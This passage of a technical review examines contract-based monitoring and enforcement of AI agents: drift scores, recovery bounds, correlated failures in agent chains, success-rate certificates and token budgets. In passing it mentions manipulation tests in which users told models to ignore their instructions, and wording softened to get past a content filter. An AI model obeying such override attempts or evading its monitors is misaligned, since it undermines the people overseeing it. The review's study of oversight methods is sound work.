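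Showing that an agent reaches a high p takes many test sessions. Even if every session succeeds, it takes 299 sessions to support p ≥ 0.99 with 95% confidence. Thirty successes in thirty sessions support only a lower bound of about 0.90 at the same confidence.

Bhardwaj recommends a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Telling an agent with p = 0.95 from one with p = 0.90 would take roughly 150 to 300 sessions. Bhardwaj compares this with the 18,445 sessions needed to estimate p to within one percentage point, which is a much harder task. The August sequel, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), gives a fairer comparison. The sequential test needs about 58 sessions to tell 0.95 from 0.85, while a fixed sample accurate to within ten percentage points needs 184.

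### What recovery adds

Suppose an agent complies at each step with probability q, independently of the other steps. It then gets through T steps without a violation with probability q^T. If recovery repairs a violation with probability r, each step leaves an unrepaired violation with probability (1 − q)(1 − r). The chance of at least one unrepaired violation in T steps is at most T times that, so

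Pr(every violation is repaired) ≥ 1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

Bhardwaj describes the effect of recovery as a shift from "unreliable to deployable" in an example where q is 0.99, T is 100 and r is 0.95. Without recovery, the probability of compliance is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. With recovery, the bound is 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95%.

The 36.6% is the chance that the agent commits no violations, and recovery doesn't change it. The 95% is a lower bound on the chance that the agent repairs every violation it commits. In both cases, the agent commits one violation per session on average. That may be fine for a lapse of tone, but if the violation is a leaked account number, the relevant figure is still 36.6%.

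Bhardwaj also concludes that recovery turns exponential decay into linear decay, but only the bound is linear. If steps and repairs are independent, the exact probability that every violation is repaired is 0.9995^T, which also decays exponentially. It falls to about 37% after 2,000 steps, whereas the probability of no violation falls that far after 100. Unlike this formula, the bound remains valid if violations cluster, as long as each step's probabilities are right.

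The bound depends heavily on r. Bhardwaj reports that in a test with 12-turn sessions, recovery always worked for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only 50% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B and 17% for Mistral Large 3. With r = 0.17, the bound in the example falls to 17%, which is useless because the chance of having no violation to repair is already 36.6%.

### The drift score and its model

Bhardwaj uses "drift" for an agent's gradual departure from its specified behaviour during a session. The drift score at step t is

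D(t) = w_c × D_compliance(t) + w_d × D_distributional(t)

where the two weights add up to 1. The first part is the weighted share of constraints that the agent is breaking. The second compares the agent's recent mix of actions with the mix in a reference session known to be compliant. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no action in common. Suppose an agent breaks 2 of 12 equally weighted constraints and its divergence is 0.10. With the default weights of 0.6 and 0.4, D is about 0.14. The second part is meant as an early warning, since an agent's habits may change before it breaks a rule.

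To predict how drift develops, Bhardwaj assumes that it follows the equation

dD = (α − γD)dt + σdW

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts without correction, γD is a correction that grows with the drift, and σdW is random noise. Drift settles around D = α/γ, where α and the correction cancel, with a variance of σ²/(2γ). For example, if α is 0.02 per turn, γ is 0.2 and σ is 0.05, the long-run mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.08.

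The mathematics is standard, but the model fits a drift score poorly. Its long-run distribution is normal and therefore unbounded, while the score must lie between 0 and 1. In the example just given, about 10% of the distribution lies below 0. Bhardwaj argues that this part is negligible for well-designed contracts, where the noise is small. The theorem's main condition, γ > α, is also weak, because it guarantees only that mean drift stays below 1, and no drift score can exceed 1 anyway.

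The 12-turn sessions don't show the predicted pattern either, in which drift on average changes fastest at the beginning and then levels off. GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth, and the other three models also drifted more in the second half. The fitted model explained about half to three-quarters of the variation (R² between 0.49 and 0.75). Bhardwaj concludes that drift stayed bounded, but the sessions ended while it was still rising.

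Bhardwaj also had no drift scores for agents without a contract, reasoning that they had no specification to drift from, so the test cannot show that contracts reduced drift. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a different framework, credits Agent Behavioral Contracts with "strict drift limits", but those limits hold only if the drift equation is correct. Bhardwaj and colleagues list the drift model as "theory only" and estimate none of its three parameters.

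The published drift scores seem to contain no early warning. In the main experiment, each model's mean drift equals 1 minus the average of its hard and soft compliance, apart from rounding. For Mistral Large 3, that is 1 − (0.882 + 0.810)/2 = 0.154, which matches the reported value. The comparison of action mixes therefore appears to have added nothing to the scores. The same calculation gives a mean drift of about 0.03 for the agents without contracts, compared with 0.10 for those with contracts.

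### The main experiment

Bhardwaj tested seven models from six companies as financial advisers, on ten tasks such as retirement planning and debt consolidation. Each model completed 30 sessions with a contract and 30 without, for a total of 420 six-turn sessions. The contract had 12 conditions that applied during a session. The hard conditions included bans on leaking personal data and making unauthorized trades, and the soft ones covered things like tone.

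Agents with a contract had its rules in their prompt, and this alone could change their behaviour. When an agent broke a soft constraint, it received a corrective prompt and one more attempt. AgentAssert logged hard violations without blocking them, so the experiment didn't test blocking.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, judged all 12 conditions in a single call per turn. It was also one of the seven models tested. Bhardwaj planned to check the judge against a human expert on 100 sessions but does not report how often they agreed.

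The cloud provider's content filter unexpectedly blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate sessions because contract wording such as "prohibited" and "session termination" triggered it. Bhardwaj had to soften the wording and use a less restrictive filter. A company that adds a contract to an existing filter should test the two together.

These are the results for four of the models and the mean of all seven. Violations are per session.

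| Model | Hard compliance, with / without contract | Soft compliance, with / without | Soft violations, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.831 / 1.000 | 6.07 / 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.946 / 0.914 | 0.819 / 0.970 | 6.50 / 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 / 0.997 | 0.855 / 0.987 | 5.23 / 0.00 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.882 / 0.838 | 0.810 / 0.987 | 6.83 / 0.20 |
| Mean of all seven | 0.973 / 0.961 | 0.829 / 0.982 | 6.15 / 0.10 |

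Hard compliance was slightly higher with contracts, but the difference was statistically significant only for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 3. The average scores also make hard compliance look better than it was. One hard violation is enough to break a contract, but Mistral's score of 0.882 corresponds to 4.23 hard violations per session, and Claude's 0.946 to 1.93. Bhardwaj doesn't report the share of sessions without a hard violation, which is what p measures.

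In a further 720 sessions, Bhardwaj had the user try to manipulate four of the models on the third turn, for instance by telling them to ignore their instructions. After these attempts, average hard compliance in the sessions with contracts was between 0.911 and 1.000. The results don't include hard compliance for the agents without contracts, so they don't show how much of this resilience came from the contract.

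### The transparency effect and its difficulty

Agents with contracts scored lower on soft compliance than agents without them, 0.829 compared with 0.982. The difference appeared in all seven models and was significant at p < 0.0001 in each. Bhardwaj calls this the "transparency effect" and considers it the central finding. In Bhardwaj's interpretation, agents without contracts score nearly perfectly because they have no soft constraints to violate, not because they behave better. A contract gives the monitor something to check on every turn, and the monitor then finds about six violations per session that would otherwise go unnoticed. Bhardwaj compares this to adding tests to a program, which reveals bugs but doesn't cause them. On this view, a contract is useful because it makes violations measurable, even if it doesn't eliminate them.

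Bhardwaj also checked the agents without contracts, using AgentAssert to replay their sessions afterwards, reportedly with the same evaluator and conditions. The replay found between 0.00 and 0.30 soft violations per session, compared with 5.23 to 6.83 for the agents with contracts. If the agents without contracts had been committing about six violations per session unnoticed, the replay should have found about that many.

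Bhardwaj answers that the replay finds violations only because it applies the contract retroactively, and that a real deployment without contracts would miss even those. This explains why a company might overlook 0.30 violations per session, but not where the other six came from.

The contract may have made the agents' replies worse, for example because the added rules or corrective prompts led to stilted answers. Alternatively, the measurement may have worked differently in the two groups, as some of the published figures suggest. For GPT-5.2, the groups differed by 33.82 standard deviations. Together with the mean of 6.07 soft violations per session, this implies that 28 of its 30 sessions with a contract had exactly six violations and the other two had seven. Real lapses would probably vary more. Six violations in six turns looks more like one condition that failed automatically on every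 turn, although Bhardwaj doesn't report which conditions the agents broke.

The figures for the group without contracts are also inconsistent. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini have 0.00 soft violations per session but soft compliance scores of 0.987 and 0.993, and a score below 1 requires at least one violation.

Bhardwaj and colleagues are more cautious in the sequel, where they write that the comparison group shows approximately zero soft violations "by construction", because an agent without monitoring cannot report one. This is hard to reconcile with the replay. If the group's count was bound to be near zero, its score of 0.982 does not measure how those agents behaved, and the comparison cannot show whether contracts helped or harmed. But if the replay was a genuine measurement, it contradicts the claim that the violations had been there all along.

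### What happened without recovery

Bhardwaj tested five versions of a contract with four models to find out which parts of it matter, and scored each version on a reliability index that combines compliance, drift, recovery and resistance to stress. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

| Version of the contract | Soft compliance | Soft violations | Drift | Reliability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
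| Full contract | 0.831 | 6.07 | 0.084 | 0.949 |
| Hard constraints only | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.084 | 0.975 |
| Soft constraints only | 0.831 | 6.07 | 0.084 | 0.741 |
| Drift score only | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.084 | 0.975 |
| Full contract without recovery | 0.831 | 6.07 | 0.084 | 0.741 |

Removing the soft constraints raises the index, but Bhardwaj rightly warns that this doesn't mean the agent improved. A contract without soft constraints gets a perfect soft score because it has none to violate.

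The result for recovery calls for the same caution, because it comes mostly from the index's formula. Without recovery, the index fell by an average of 0.209 across the four models, and Bhardwaj concludes that recovery makes the largest contribution. But the number of soft violations stayed the same for every model. With the default weights given in the sequel (0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20), GPT-5.2's score of 0.949 with recovery includes the maximum from both of the 0.20 terms. Losing one of those terms accounts for nearly the whole drop.

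It isn't clear whether recovery could have lowered the violation count. Bhardwaj says in one passage that AgentAssert scores a reply before any repair, and in another that it scores the corrected reply. If the second description is right, the repairs removed no violations on average. The main experiment made 2,520 model calls, or one for each of the six turns in its 420 sessions. That leaves no calls for second attempts, unless Bhardwaj counted only the first attempts.

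The identical averages are a problem in themselves. Bhardwaj describes the test as 600 independent sessions, in which the agents saw different rules depending on the version. Independent sessions with a random model should give slightly different results, but each model's drift is the same to three decimals in all five versions, and its soft compliance is the same in all three versions that have soft constraints. Bhardwaj says this is because drift depends only on the agent's actions, not the constraints, but that wouldn't make the actions identical in separate sessions. Even in the version with no constraints, the drift figures match the compliance scores under the full contract.

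Token use suggests a simpler explanation, that there were only 120 sessions and AgentAssert scored each one in five ways. The reported 600 sessions used 3.11 million tokens, or about 5,200 each. Sessions of the same length in the main experiment averaged about 24,500 tokens, and even those with Llama 3.3 70B, the cheapest model to run, averaged 13,300. Spread over 120 sessions, the 3.11 million tokens would average about 25,900 each. If there were only 120 sessions, the test compares five ways of scoring the same behaviour and cannot show how any part of the contract affects an agent.

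### Conditions that depend on other software

An AgentAssert contract can require that `output.tone_score` is at least 0.7. The library checks the score against that minimum but doesn't calculate the score. Bhardwaj acknowledges that other software has to supply such values, such as a program that classifies tone or detects personal data. The condition is therefore only as reliable as that software. If a classifier gives a rude reply a score of 0.8, the reply meets the condition.

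Bhardwaj's benchmark of 200 invented scenarios doesn't measure how often a detector would miss an account number in a real reply. The scenarios already contained fields such as `pii_detected: true`, where PII stands for personally identifiable information. AgentAssert found every violation, but this shows only that the library evaluates its own contracts correctly.

The reported checking time, under 10 milliseconds per action, likewise excludes the time needed to call a model. In the main experiment, the checks required a call to GPT-4o-mini on every turn, which Bhardwaj acknowledges adds cost and delay.

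AgentAssert also doesn't correct soft violations unless a developer has written code to do so. By default, it only emits an event, which is a message that other programs can receive.

### Lessons from building the enforcement software

Most of the sequel concerns whether agents that work together fail independently, but it also reports what went wrong in the software itself. One lesson is that blocking isn't possible everywhere. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe three places to intercept an action:

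- **Inside the agent framework:** the validator sees the call and knows which agent made it, but each framework needs its own adapter.
- **Between the agent and its tools:** the validator sees every call in a standard form, whatever the framework.
- **On the network connection to the model's provider:** the validator has to reconstruct the call from raw traffic and may not know which agent made it.

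Some host programs don't let outside code stop a call before it runs. The validator can then only withhold the result, which doesn't stop a payment. AgentAssert now comes with a list of these hosts. Without it, the shop could see a setting labelled "enforcement enabled" and wrongly assume that it can prevent an excessive refund.

A check can also crash or fail to load its contract. The harness must then either allow or block the action, and Weng and colleagues found many programs that allow it by default. Bhardwaj and colleagues add that the record needs a third verdict, "unevaluated", next to "compliant" and "violating". Suppose 90 of 100 actions pass, 5 fail, and the validator cannot check the other 5. Counting the unchecked actions as compliant gives a rate of 95%, and counting them as violations gives 90%. AgentAssert leaves them out, which gives 94.7%. This is only fair if the unchecked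 actions resemble the rest, so an operator should also look at how many actions went unchecked.

The most instructive fault was a mismatch in field names. One part of an earlier version stored a result under the single name `output.pii_detected`, while another stored `pii_detected` inside a larger record called `output`. A condition written for the first form worked during enforcement, but during measurement the library couldn't find the field and treated the condition as false without reporting an error. The same contract therefore produced two different compliance rates. The developers fixed this by using the single-name form throughout. They also found two other defects that gave wrong numbers without an error, one of them in a drift calculation.

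This kind of naming fault could make a condition fail on every turn in one group and never in the other, a pattern much like that of the soft violations in the main experiment. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't say whether any of the defects affected those results. In the sequel, they cite the earlier figures without repeating the experiments.

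## When several contracted agents are combined

A shop could use one agent to draft refunds from customers' emails and another to check the drafts and pay. If each agent has its own contract, the shop needs to know what the two contracts guarantee together. In February 2026, Bhardwaj proved that the contracts of two agents in a chain A → B, where B works on A's output, combine into one under four conditions. Calculating how often the combined contract holds requires a fifth condition, a form of independence between the agents. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested independence in August, two copies of one model tended to fail on the same tasks.

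### Four conditions for a chain

The combined contract has A's precondition, both agents' invariants and action rules, a joint recovery plan, and a handoff invariant, which is a condition on what passes from A to B. A's postcondition is the set of states in which A can finish with all its invariants holding. If A and B each satisfy their own contract, the chain satisfies the combined one under the conditions below. The examples come from an invented loan pipeline where one agent takes in applications, a second analyses the risk and a third decides.

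| Condition | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible types | A's output has a form that B accepts | The intake agent passes on a record with required fields missing |
| Sufficient postcondition | A's postcondition and the handoff invariant together imply B's precondition | The analysis agent needs a credit score that the intake agent never retrieved |
| Consistent action rules | B's rules forbid nothing that A's rules allow | The decision agent tries to read demographic data, which the pipeline's rules forbid |
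| Harmless recovery | After A's recovery steps, B's precondition still holds | The analysis agent asks for the applicant's data again, and the new data no longer suit the decision agent |

The first two conditions serve the same purpose as the shared middle condition in Hoare's chaining rule. Bhardwaj added the others because agents have rules about permitted actions, and because one agent's recovery can change data that another depends on.

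The proof shows only that A's invariants hold while A works and B's hold while B works, although the combined contract seems to guarantee that both sets hold throughout. If one of A's invariants is that no money has moved, B breaks it by paying the refund. The third condition also rules out some sensible designs. A shop might let the drafting agent email customers and forbid the paying agent to do so, but then A's rules allow something that B's forbid. AgentAssert checks none of the conditions, so a developer who combines two contracts has to check them.

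### Multiplying success rates

Suppose A satisfies its contract with probability p_A, B with probability p_B, and the handoff invariant holds with probability p_h. Bhardwaj's bound for the chain is

p_chain ≥ p_A × p_B × p_h

The fifth condition, conditional independence, justifies the multiplication. It requires that once B has received a valid handoff, its chance of success doesn't depend on what happened inside A. Longer chains have more factors, so their bound is lower. With five agents that each succeed 95% of the time and four handoffs that each succeed 98% of the time, the bound is 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴, or about 0.71, so the chain could fail on more than a quarter of its tasks.

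Whether multiplication is correct depends on how the shop measures p_B. If it counts only tasks on which A succeeded and the handoff was valid, multiplication is correct by the definition of conditional probability, even if the agents' successes aren't independent. Bhardwaj's proof uses p_B in roughly this sense. But a dashboard is more likely to show B's overall success rate, which includes tasks on which A failed or the handoff was invalid. Multiplying overall rates gives the right answer only if the agents' successes are independent.

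Bhardwaj wrote that separate instances of a model satisfy the fifth condition, but also that agents sharing an underlying model may violate it, and both descriptions fit two instances of the same model.

### Two copies of one model

Bhardwaj and colleagues registered their hypotheses and sample sizes in advance, then ran 18,000 missions through a two-agent chain. The missions were short retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code checked whether each agent had met its hard constraints, so the scores didn't depend on a model's judgement. The first agent, A, was always Mistral Small 24B. The second, B, was another instance of that model, the smaller Ministral 8B from the same vendor, or Google's Gemma 3 12B, with 6,000 missions for each.

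| Agent B | Both failed | Only A failed | Only B failed | Both succeeded | Both failed, as a share of missions with any failure | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 | 90.0% | 784 |
| Same vendor, different model | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different vendor | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 | 79.4% | 107 |

If the two copies of Mistral Small had failed independently at the same rates, both would have failed on only about 24% of the missions where at least one failed. The odds ratio divides B's odds of failing when A failed by its odds of failing when A succeeded, so it would be 1 if the failures were unrelated.

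Using a different model for B clearly weakened the association. Changing the vendor as well brought no reliable further drop. The share of joint failures even rose from 73.6% to 79.4%, mainly because Ministral 8B is a weaker model that often failed alone. The odds ratio is less sensitive to such differences in failure rates, and its fall from 131 to 107 could be due to chance. (The researchers decided to emphasize the odds ratio only after they had seen the data, which they disclose.)

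The experiment had only one model in each category, so it cannot show whether mixing vendors helps in general. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, errors were slightly more correlated within a vendor than between vendors. The average correlations were 0.53 within a vendor and 0.46 between vendors on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set.

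The 90% figure may not hold for the strongest models or for long tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues used models with 8 to 24 billion parameters and limited replies to 160 tokens, and each agent failed more than a third of its missions.

### The direction of the error

Assuming independence can make a system look better or worse than it is, depending on how the agents are arranged. In the same-model missions, A succeeded 60.6% of the time and B 62.9%. The table compares the actual counts with what these rates would imply if the agents were independent.

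| Arrangement | Success rate if independent | Success rate in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents must succeed | 0.606 × 0.629 = 38% | 3,582 / 6,000 = 60% |
| One success is enough | 1 − 0.394 × 0.371 = 85% | 1 − 2,177 / 6,000 = 64% |

When both agents must succeed, multiplying their success rates gives too pessimistic an estimate, because their failures tend to coincide and a second failure does no further harm to a mission that has already failed. When one agent is a backup for the other, assuming independence is too optimistic, because coinciding failures leave the shop without a working agent. The error is about 22 percentage points in both cases, because it equals the covariance between the two agents' successes.

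In the first paper, Bhardwaj calls the product of the agents' success rates "optimistic" for agents that share a model, but elsewhere calls it "conservative" when successes are positively correlated. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove in the sequel that the second description is correct for a two-agent chain when the product uses overall success rates. Yet in their registered hypothesis, they call the product "anti-conservative" while predicting that the chain would succeed more often than the product implies.

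The backup figure in the table is recalculated from runs in which B received A's output, whereas a real backup would work separately. The researchers also tested agents that worked separately in smaller secondary experiments, including one in which three agents did the same mission and two had to succeed. Two copies of Mistral Small that never saw each other's work both failed on 83% to 85% of the missions where at least one failed. A shop that adds a second copy of the same model as a backup would therefore gain much less protection than if the two copies failed independently.

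### How failures come to coincide

In a chain where agent A hands its work to agent B, a failure by A can cause B to fail. In the same-model missions, B succeeded 98.6% of the time when A succeeded and failed 92.0% of the time when A failed. A further test used Grok 4.5 as A and Mistral Small as B. Grok 4.5 failed on 1.7% of 1,901 missions, and Mistral Small failed on 5.9%, compared with 37% when A was also Mistral Small. B's failures in the main experiment seem to have come largely from what A handed over.

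This makes the chain an imperfect test of the fifth condition, which concerns only missions with a valid handoff. The published results don't separate those missions from the rest, but they do show that multiplying the agents' overall success rates is wrong.

When agents work separately, with no handoffs between them, they probably fail together because the same tasks are hard for every copy. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied 2.5 million estimates of hard-to-look-up quantities from 15 open-weight models. On any given question, a model's answers varied independently around their average, but that average was often far from the truth, and every copy shared that error. Across questions, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if not. Combining the answers of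 30 copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tests based on the card game Hanabi. It attributes most of the excess joint errors to shared difficulty, and only part of them to the copies having read the same transcript. Choosing a sufficiently different model may help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that pairs of models that seem to have been produced in more different ways tend to fail together less often, although one of its three estimates is compatible with no effect.

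### Bounds without independence

An operator can drop the independence assumption and prepare for the worst case. For a chain, the worst case is that failures never coincide, so that each agent ruins a different set of missions. With m agents whose success rates are p₁ to p_m, the probability that all succeed is at least

max(0, p₁ + … + p_m − (m − 1))

This bound often guarantees nothing. If four agents each fail on 25% of missions, their failures could all fall on different missions, so that every mission fails and the guaranteed success rate is zero. The bound is more useful when failures are rare. In the five-agent example, if the figures are overall success rates, the failure rates of the agents and handoffs add up to 33%, so the guaranteed success rate is 67%. This is not much below the 71% obtained by assuming independence.

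Another option is to estimate the dependence between agents from data. A common choice is the one-factor Gaussian copula, a statistical model in which a single hidden factor, such as mission difficulty, affects all agents. With three agents, this model can overestimate the chance that all of them succeed. Suppose each agent succeeds on 60% of missions and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The fitted copula puts the chance that all three succeed at 39.2%, but the same measurements are compatible with a true rate of only 33.0%.

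More data can make this worse. A 95% lower confidence bound should be at or below the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. If the copula is wrong, the bound converges to 39.2% as the sample grows, so it eventually exceeds the true rate of 33.0%. In simulations of this case, the bound was at or below the true rate in 72 of 200 experiments with 250 missions each, but in only 2 of 200 with 2,000 missions each. When the copula was correct, the bound was valid about 95% of the time at every sample size. We cannot tell whether the copula is correct from the rates for single agents and pairs.

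Chen found a comparable error in real data from 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas a Gaussian copula fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3%. The observed rate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but its 95% confidence interval, 3.0% to 8.1%, excludes the prediction.

### A floor from linear programming

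Bhardwaj and colleagues instead look for the lowest success rate consistent with the measurements. In the three-agent example, let t be the share of missions on which all three succeed. The first agent succeeds with only the second on 46.5% − t of missions, with only the third on another 46.5% − t, and with both on t. These add up to 93% − t, which cannot exceed the first agent's overall success rate of 60%, so t is at least 33%.

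The general method works as follows.

1. List every pattern of success and failure. With m agents there are 2^m patterns, or 16 for four agents.
2. Treat the share of missions that follow each pattern as an unknown. The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1.
3. Require the shares to reproduce the measured success rates of single agents, pairs and, if available, larger groups.
4. Use linear programming, a standard technique for optimization under linear constraints, to find the smallest possible share for the pattern in which every agent succeeds.

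Measured rates contain sampling error, so the certificate replaces each one with a confidence interval. The intervals are wide enough to contain all the true rates at once with 95% confidence. If they contain all the true rates, the resulting floor is valid regardless of how the agents depend on each other.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried this on 717 missions with four copies of Mistral Small, where all four succeeded on 53.28% of missions.

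| Measurements used | Possible success rates, ignoring sampling error | Certified floor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 single agents and 6 pairs | 0.5077 to 0.5565 | 0.2455 |
| The same, plus 4 groups of three | 0.5272 to 0.5342 | 0.4116 |

The extra measurements raised the lower bound on the rate by about 17 percentage points. Nearly all of the remaining gap to 0.5328 comes from the allowance for sampling error, since the bound would be 0.5272 without it. More missions would therefore narrow the gap more than finer measurements would.

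In this test, all four agents had worked on the same missions, so the researchers could count how often all four succeeded. An ordinary 95% lower bound on that success rate is about 0.50, well above the certificate's 0.41. The certificate is useful mainly when a company has tested parts of a system together but has never run the whole system. It becomes impractical for large systems, because 50 agents have more than 10¹⁵ patterns. Any change of model, task mix or arrangement invalidates it.

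Operators may also watch the success rate and stop testing when it looks good, which makes an ordinary confidence bound unreliable. The researchers offer a running test for this case. To certify a success rate above 80%, for example, a score could start at 1, grow by 12.5% after each success and halve after each failure. The system is certified when the score reaches 20. If its chance of success never exceeds 80% on any mission, given the results of earlier missions, the probability that it will ever be certified is at most 5%, however often the operator checks the results.

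The certificate then stays in force whatever happens later. In a check of the software, it stayed in force through 340 consecutive failures. This is mathematically correct, because the 5% limit covers the entire run, but the certificate is evidence only that the success rate was above 80% at some point. An operator needs a separate alarm to detect whether the system has since got worse.

### Enforcing a contract and certifying it

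Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish enforcement, which constrains what agents do, from certification, which puts a lower bound on how often they satisfy their contracts. Neither implies the other. A harness can block every refund above €80 while the two refund agents still fail to resolve many of their cases. A certified success rate of 95% doesn't prevent a wrong payment in the other 5% of cases.

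If a perfect validator at the handoff from A to B had stopped every same-model mission in which A failed, B would have received 3,634 missions and succeeded on 3,582 of them, or 98.6%. The chain would still have completed only 60% of all missions, so its certificate would be no better. But B would never have acted on A's failed work, and the harness could have retried those missions or referred them to a person.

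## Budgets as contracts: Agent Contracts and the conservation rule

Retrying a failed mission or passing it to another agent uses more tokens, so a system that handles failures well can still run up a large bill. The refund contract dealt with this by limiting one agent to ten model calls. When agents delegate work to other agents, their separate limits must also add up to no more than the system's total budget. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) builds its contracts around such limits. It is separate from Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts, which mainly govern what an agent does rather than how much it consumes.

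The framework takes its central metaphor from the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, in which programs bid for tasks and the bids determine which program does each one. Ye and Tan add limits that the work must stay within.

### Seven parts and a list of limits

An Agent Contract has the form

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

For the refund agent, the parts could look like this.

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
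|---|---|---|
| I, input | The form and validity of what the agent receives | An order number and the customer's message |
| O, output | The form and minimum quality of the result | A refund with an amount and a reason |
| S, skills | The tools the agent may use | Order lookup and refunds, but not price changes |
| R, resources | How much the agent may consume | 100,000 tokens, 10 web searches and $5 |
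| T, time | The start and the longest permitted duration | Five minutes from activation |
| Φ, success criteria | Weighted conditions for fulfilment | The refund is in the payments database |
| Ψ, termination conditions | Events that end the contract regardless of success | The shop cancels the session |

R is a budget vector, meaning a list of limits on different resources, each in its own unit. If b_i is the limit on resource i and c_i(t) is the amount consumed by time t, the contract requires

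c_i(t) ≤ b_i for every i

An agent therefore can't make up for too many web searches by saving tokens. Ye and Tan suggest a single warning figure, the largest fraction of any limit that the agent has used. If the agent has used 40,000 of 100,000 tokens, 8 of 10 searches, and a quarter of its time, the figure is 80%, because searches are closest to their limit.

The success criteria, by contrast, allow one condition to compensate for another. Each condition has a weight, and the contract counts as fulfilled when the weights of the conditions that hold add up to at least a threshold θ. Suppose the shop gives 0.5 to the refund being in the database, 0.3 to a recorded reason and 0.2 to a confirmation for the customer, with θ = 0.7. A session that meets the first two conditions scores 0.8 and counts as fulfilled, even though the customer received no confirmation. When the weights add up to 1,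 a condition is mandatory only if its weight is greater than 1 − θ, so a shop that insists on the confirmation would have to give it a weight above 0.3.

### Four endings that can overlap

A contract begins as DRAFTED and becomes ACTIVE once somebody activates it and the resources are available. It can then end in four ways, and Ye and Tan give formal conditions for each.

| Ending | Condition |
|---|---|
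| FULFILLED | The weights of the satisfied success criteria reach θ |
| VIOLATED | c_i ≥ b_i for at least one resource |
| EXPIRED | More time has passed than the permitted duration |
| TERMINATED | Somebody sends a cancellation signal |

Ye and Tan state that every contract reaches exactly one of these endings, which should make the audit log unambiguous, but their definitions allow two endings to apply at once. Their prose defines VIOLATED as a breach of any limit in R or T before the success criteria are met. The only limit in T is the duration, so a session that runs too long is both VIOLATED and EXPIRED.

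The formal conditions remove that overlap by restricting VIOLATED to resources, but several of them can still hold at once. If a session's last model call completes the task but takes the session past its token and time limits, the conditions for VIOLATED, EXPIRED and FULFILLED all hold. In the prose, fulfilment requires staying within every limit, but the formal condition omits this requirement. A harness could solve the problem by checking the conditions in a fixed order, with success last.

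The rule and the violation condition also conflict when consumption equals the budget. An agent that is allowed ten calls and finishes on the tenth has obeyed the rule, c ≤ b, but it also meets the condition for VIOLATED, c ≥ b. The harness should use c ≥ b to refuse an eleventh call and c > b to record a violation.

Some sessions fit none of the four endings. If the agent gives up with a wrong answer after a minute, with most of its tokens left, the contract stays ACTIVE until its time runs out. Ye and Tan also list unrecoverable errors among the termination conditions, but none of the endings covers them. These faults are easy to fix in code, but two developers who implement the published definitions could record the same session differently in their logs.

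### Dividing a budget among agents

When several agents share a budget B, Ye and Tan require that their total consumption stays within it:

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n ≤ B

This is the conservation rule, and it applies to each resource separately. To keep to it, the parent agent gives each worker a limit b_j and makes sure that the limits add up to no more than B. Ye and Tan recommend holding back a reserve of 10% to 15% for coordination and unexpected costs, and describe three ways of dividing the rest:

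- **Equal shares**, when nobody knows how hard the subtasks are.
- **Proportional shares**, based on an estimate of each subtask's complexity.
- **Negotiated shares**, where the workers ask for amounts and a coordinator decides, with caps to stop them from claiming too much.

Suppose the parent has 100,000 tokens and three workers, and holds back 10%. Equal shares give each worker 30,000. If the parent estimates that the subtasks' complexity is in the ratio 3:2:1, proportional shares give them 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. How well proportional shares work depends on the estimates, and the framework doesn't include a method for making them.

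Unspent tokens go back into a shared pool when a worker finishes. Ye and Tan calculate the pool as

available = reserve + the sum of (b_j − c_j) over all finished workers

With equal shares, if the first worker uses 18,000 of its 30,000 tokens, it returns 12,000, and the pool grows from 10,000 to 22,000. The total is still 100,000: 18,000 spent, 60,000 assigned to the other two workers, and 22,000 in the pool.

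The formula also has to subtract tokens that the parent has already handed out again, or a harness can't rely on it. If the second worker gets an extra 15,000, only 7,000 should remain, but the formula still gives 22,000 because the second worker hasn't finished. The parent could then give another 15,000 to the third worker. The two unfinished workers would have limits of 45,000 each, and with the 18,000 already used, the total would be 108,000. The harness also has to make each withdrawal a single step, as with two sessions refunding the same order.

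A worker can divide its own share in the same way. One with 30,000 tokens could give 12,000 to each of two helpers and keep 6,000 for itself. If every agent's own spending plus the limits it hands out fit within its limit, the whole tree stays within the original 100,000, however deep it is. The agent's own spending is easy to overlook. A parent that gives all 100,000 tokens to its workers and then uses 5,000 to combine their results has broken the rule, even though the workers' limits add up to exactly 100,000.

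### Limits that add up and spending that doesn't

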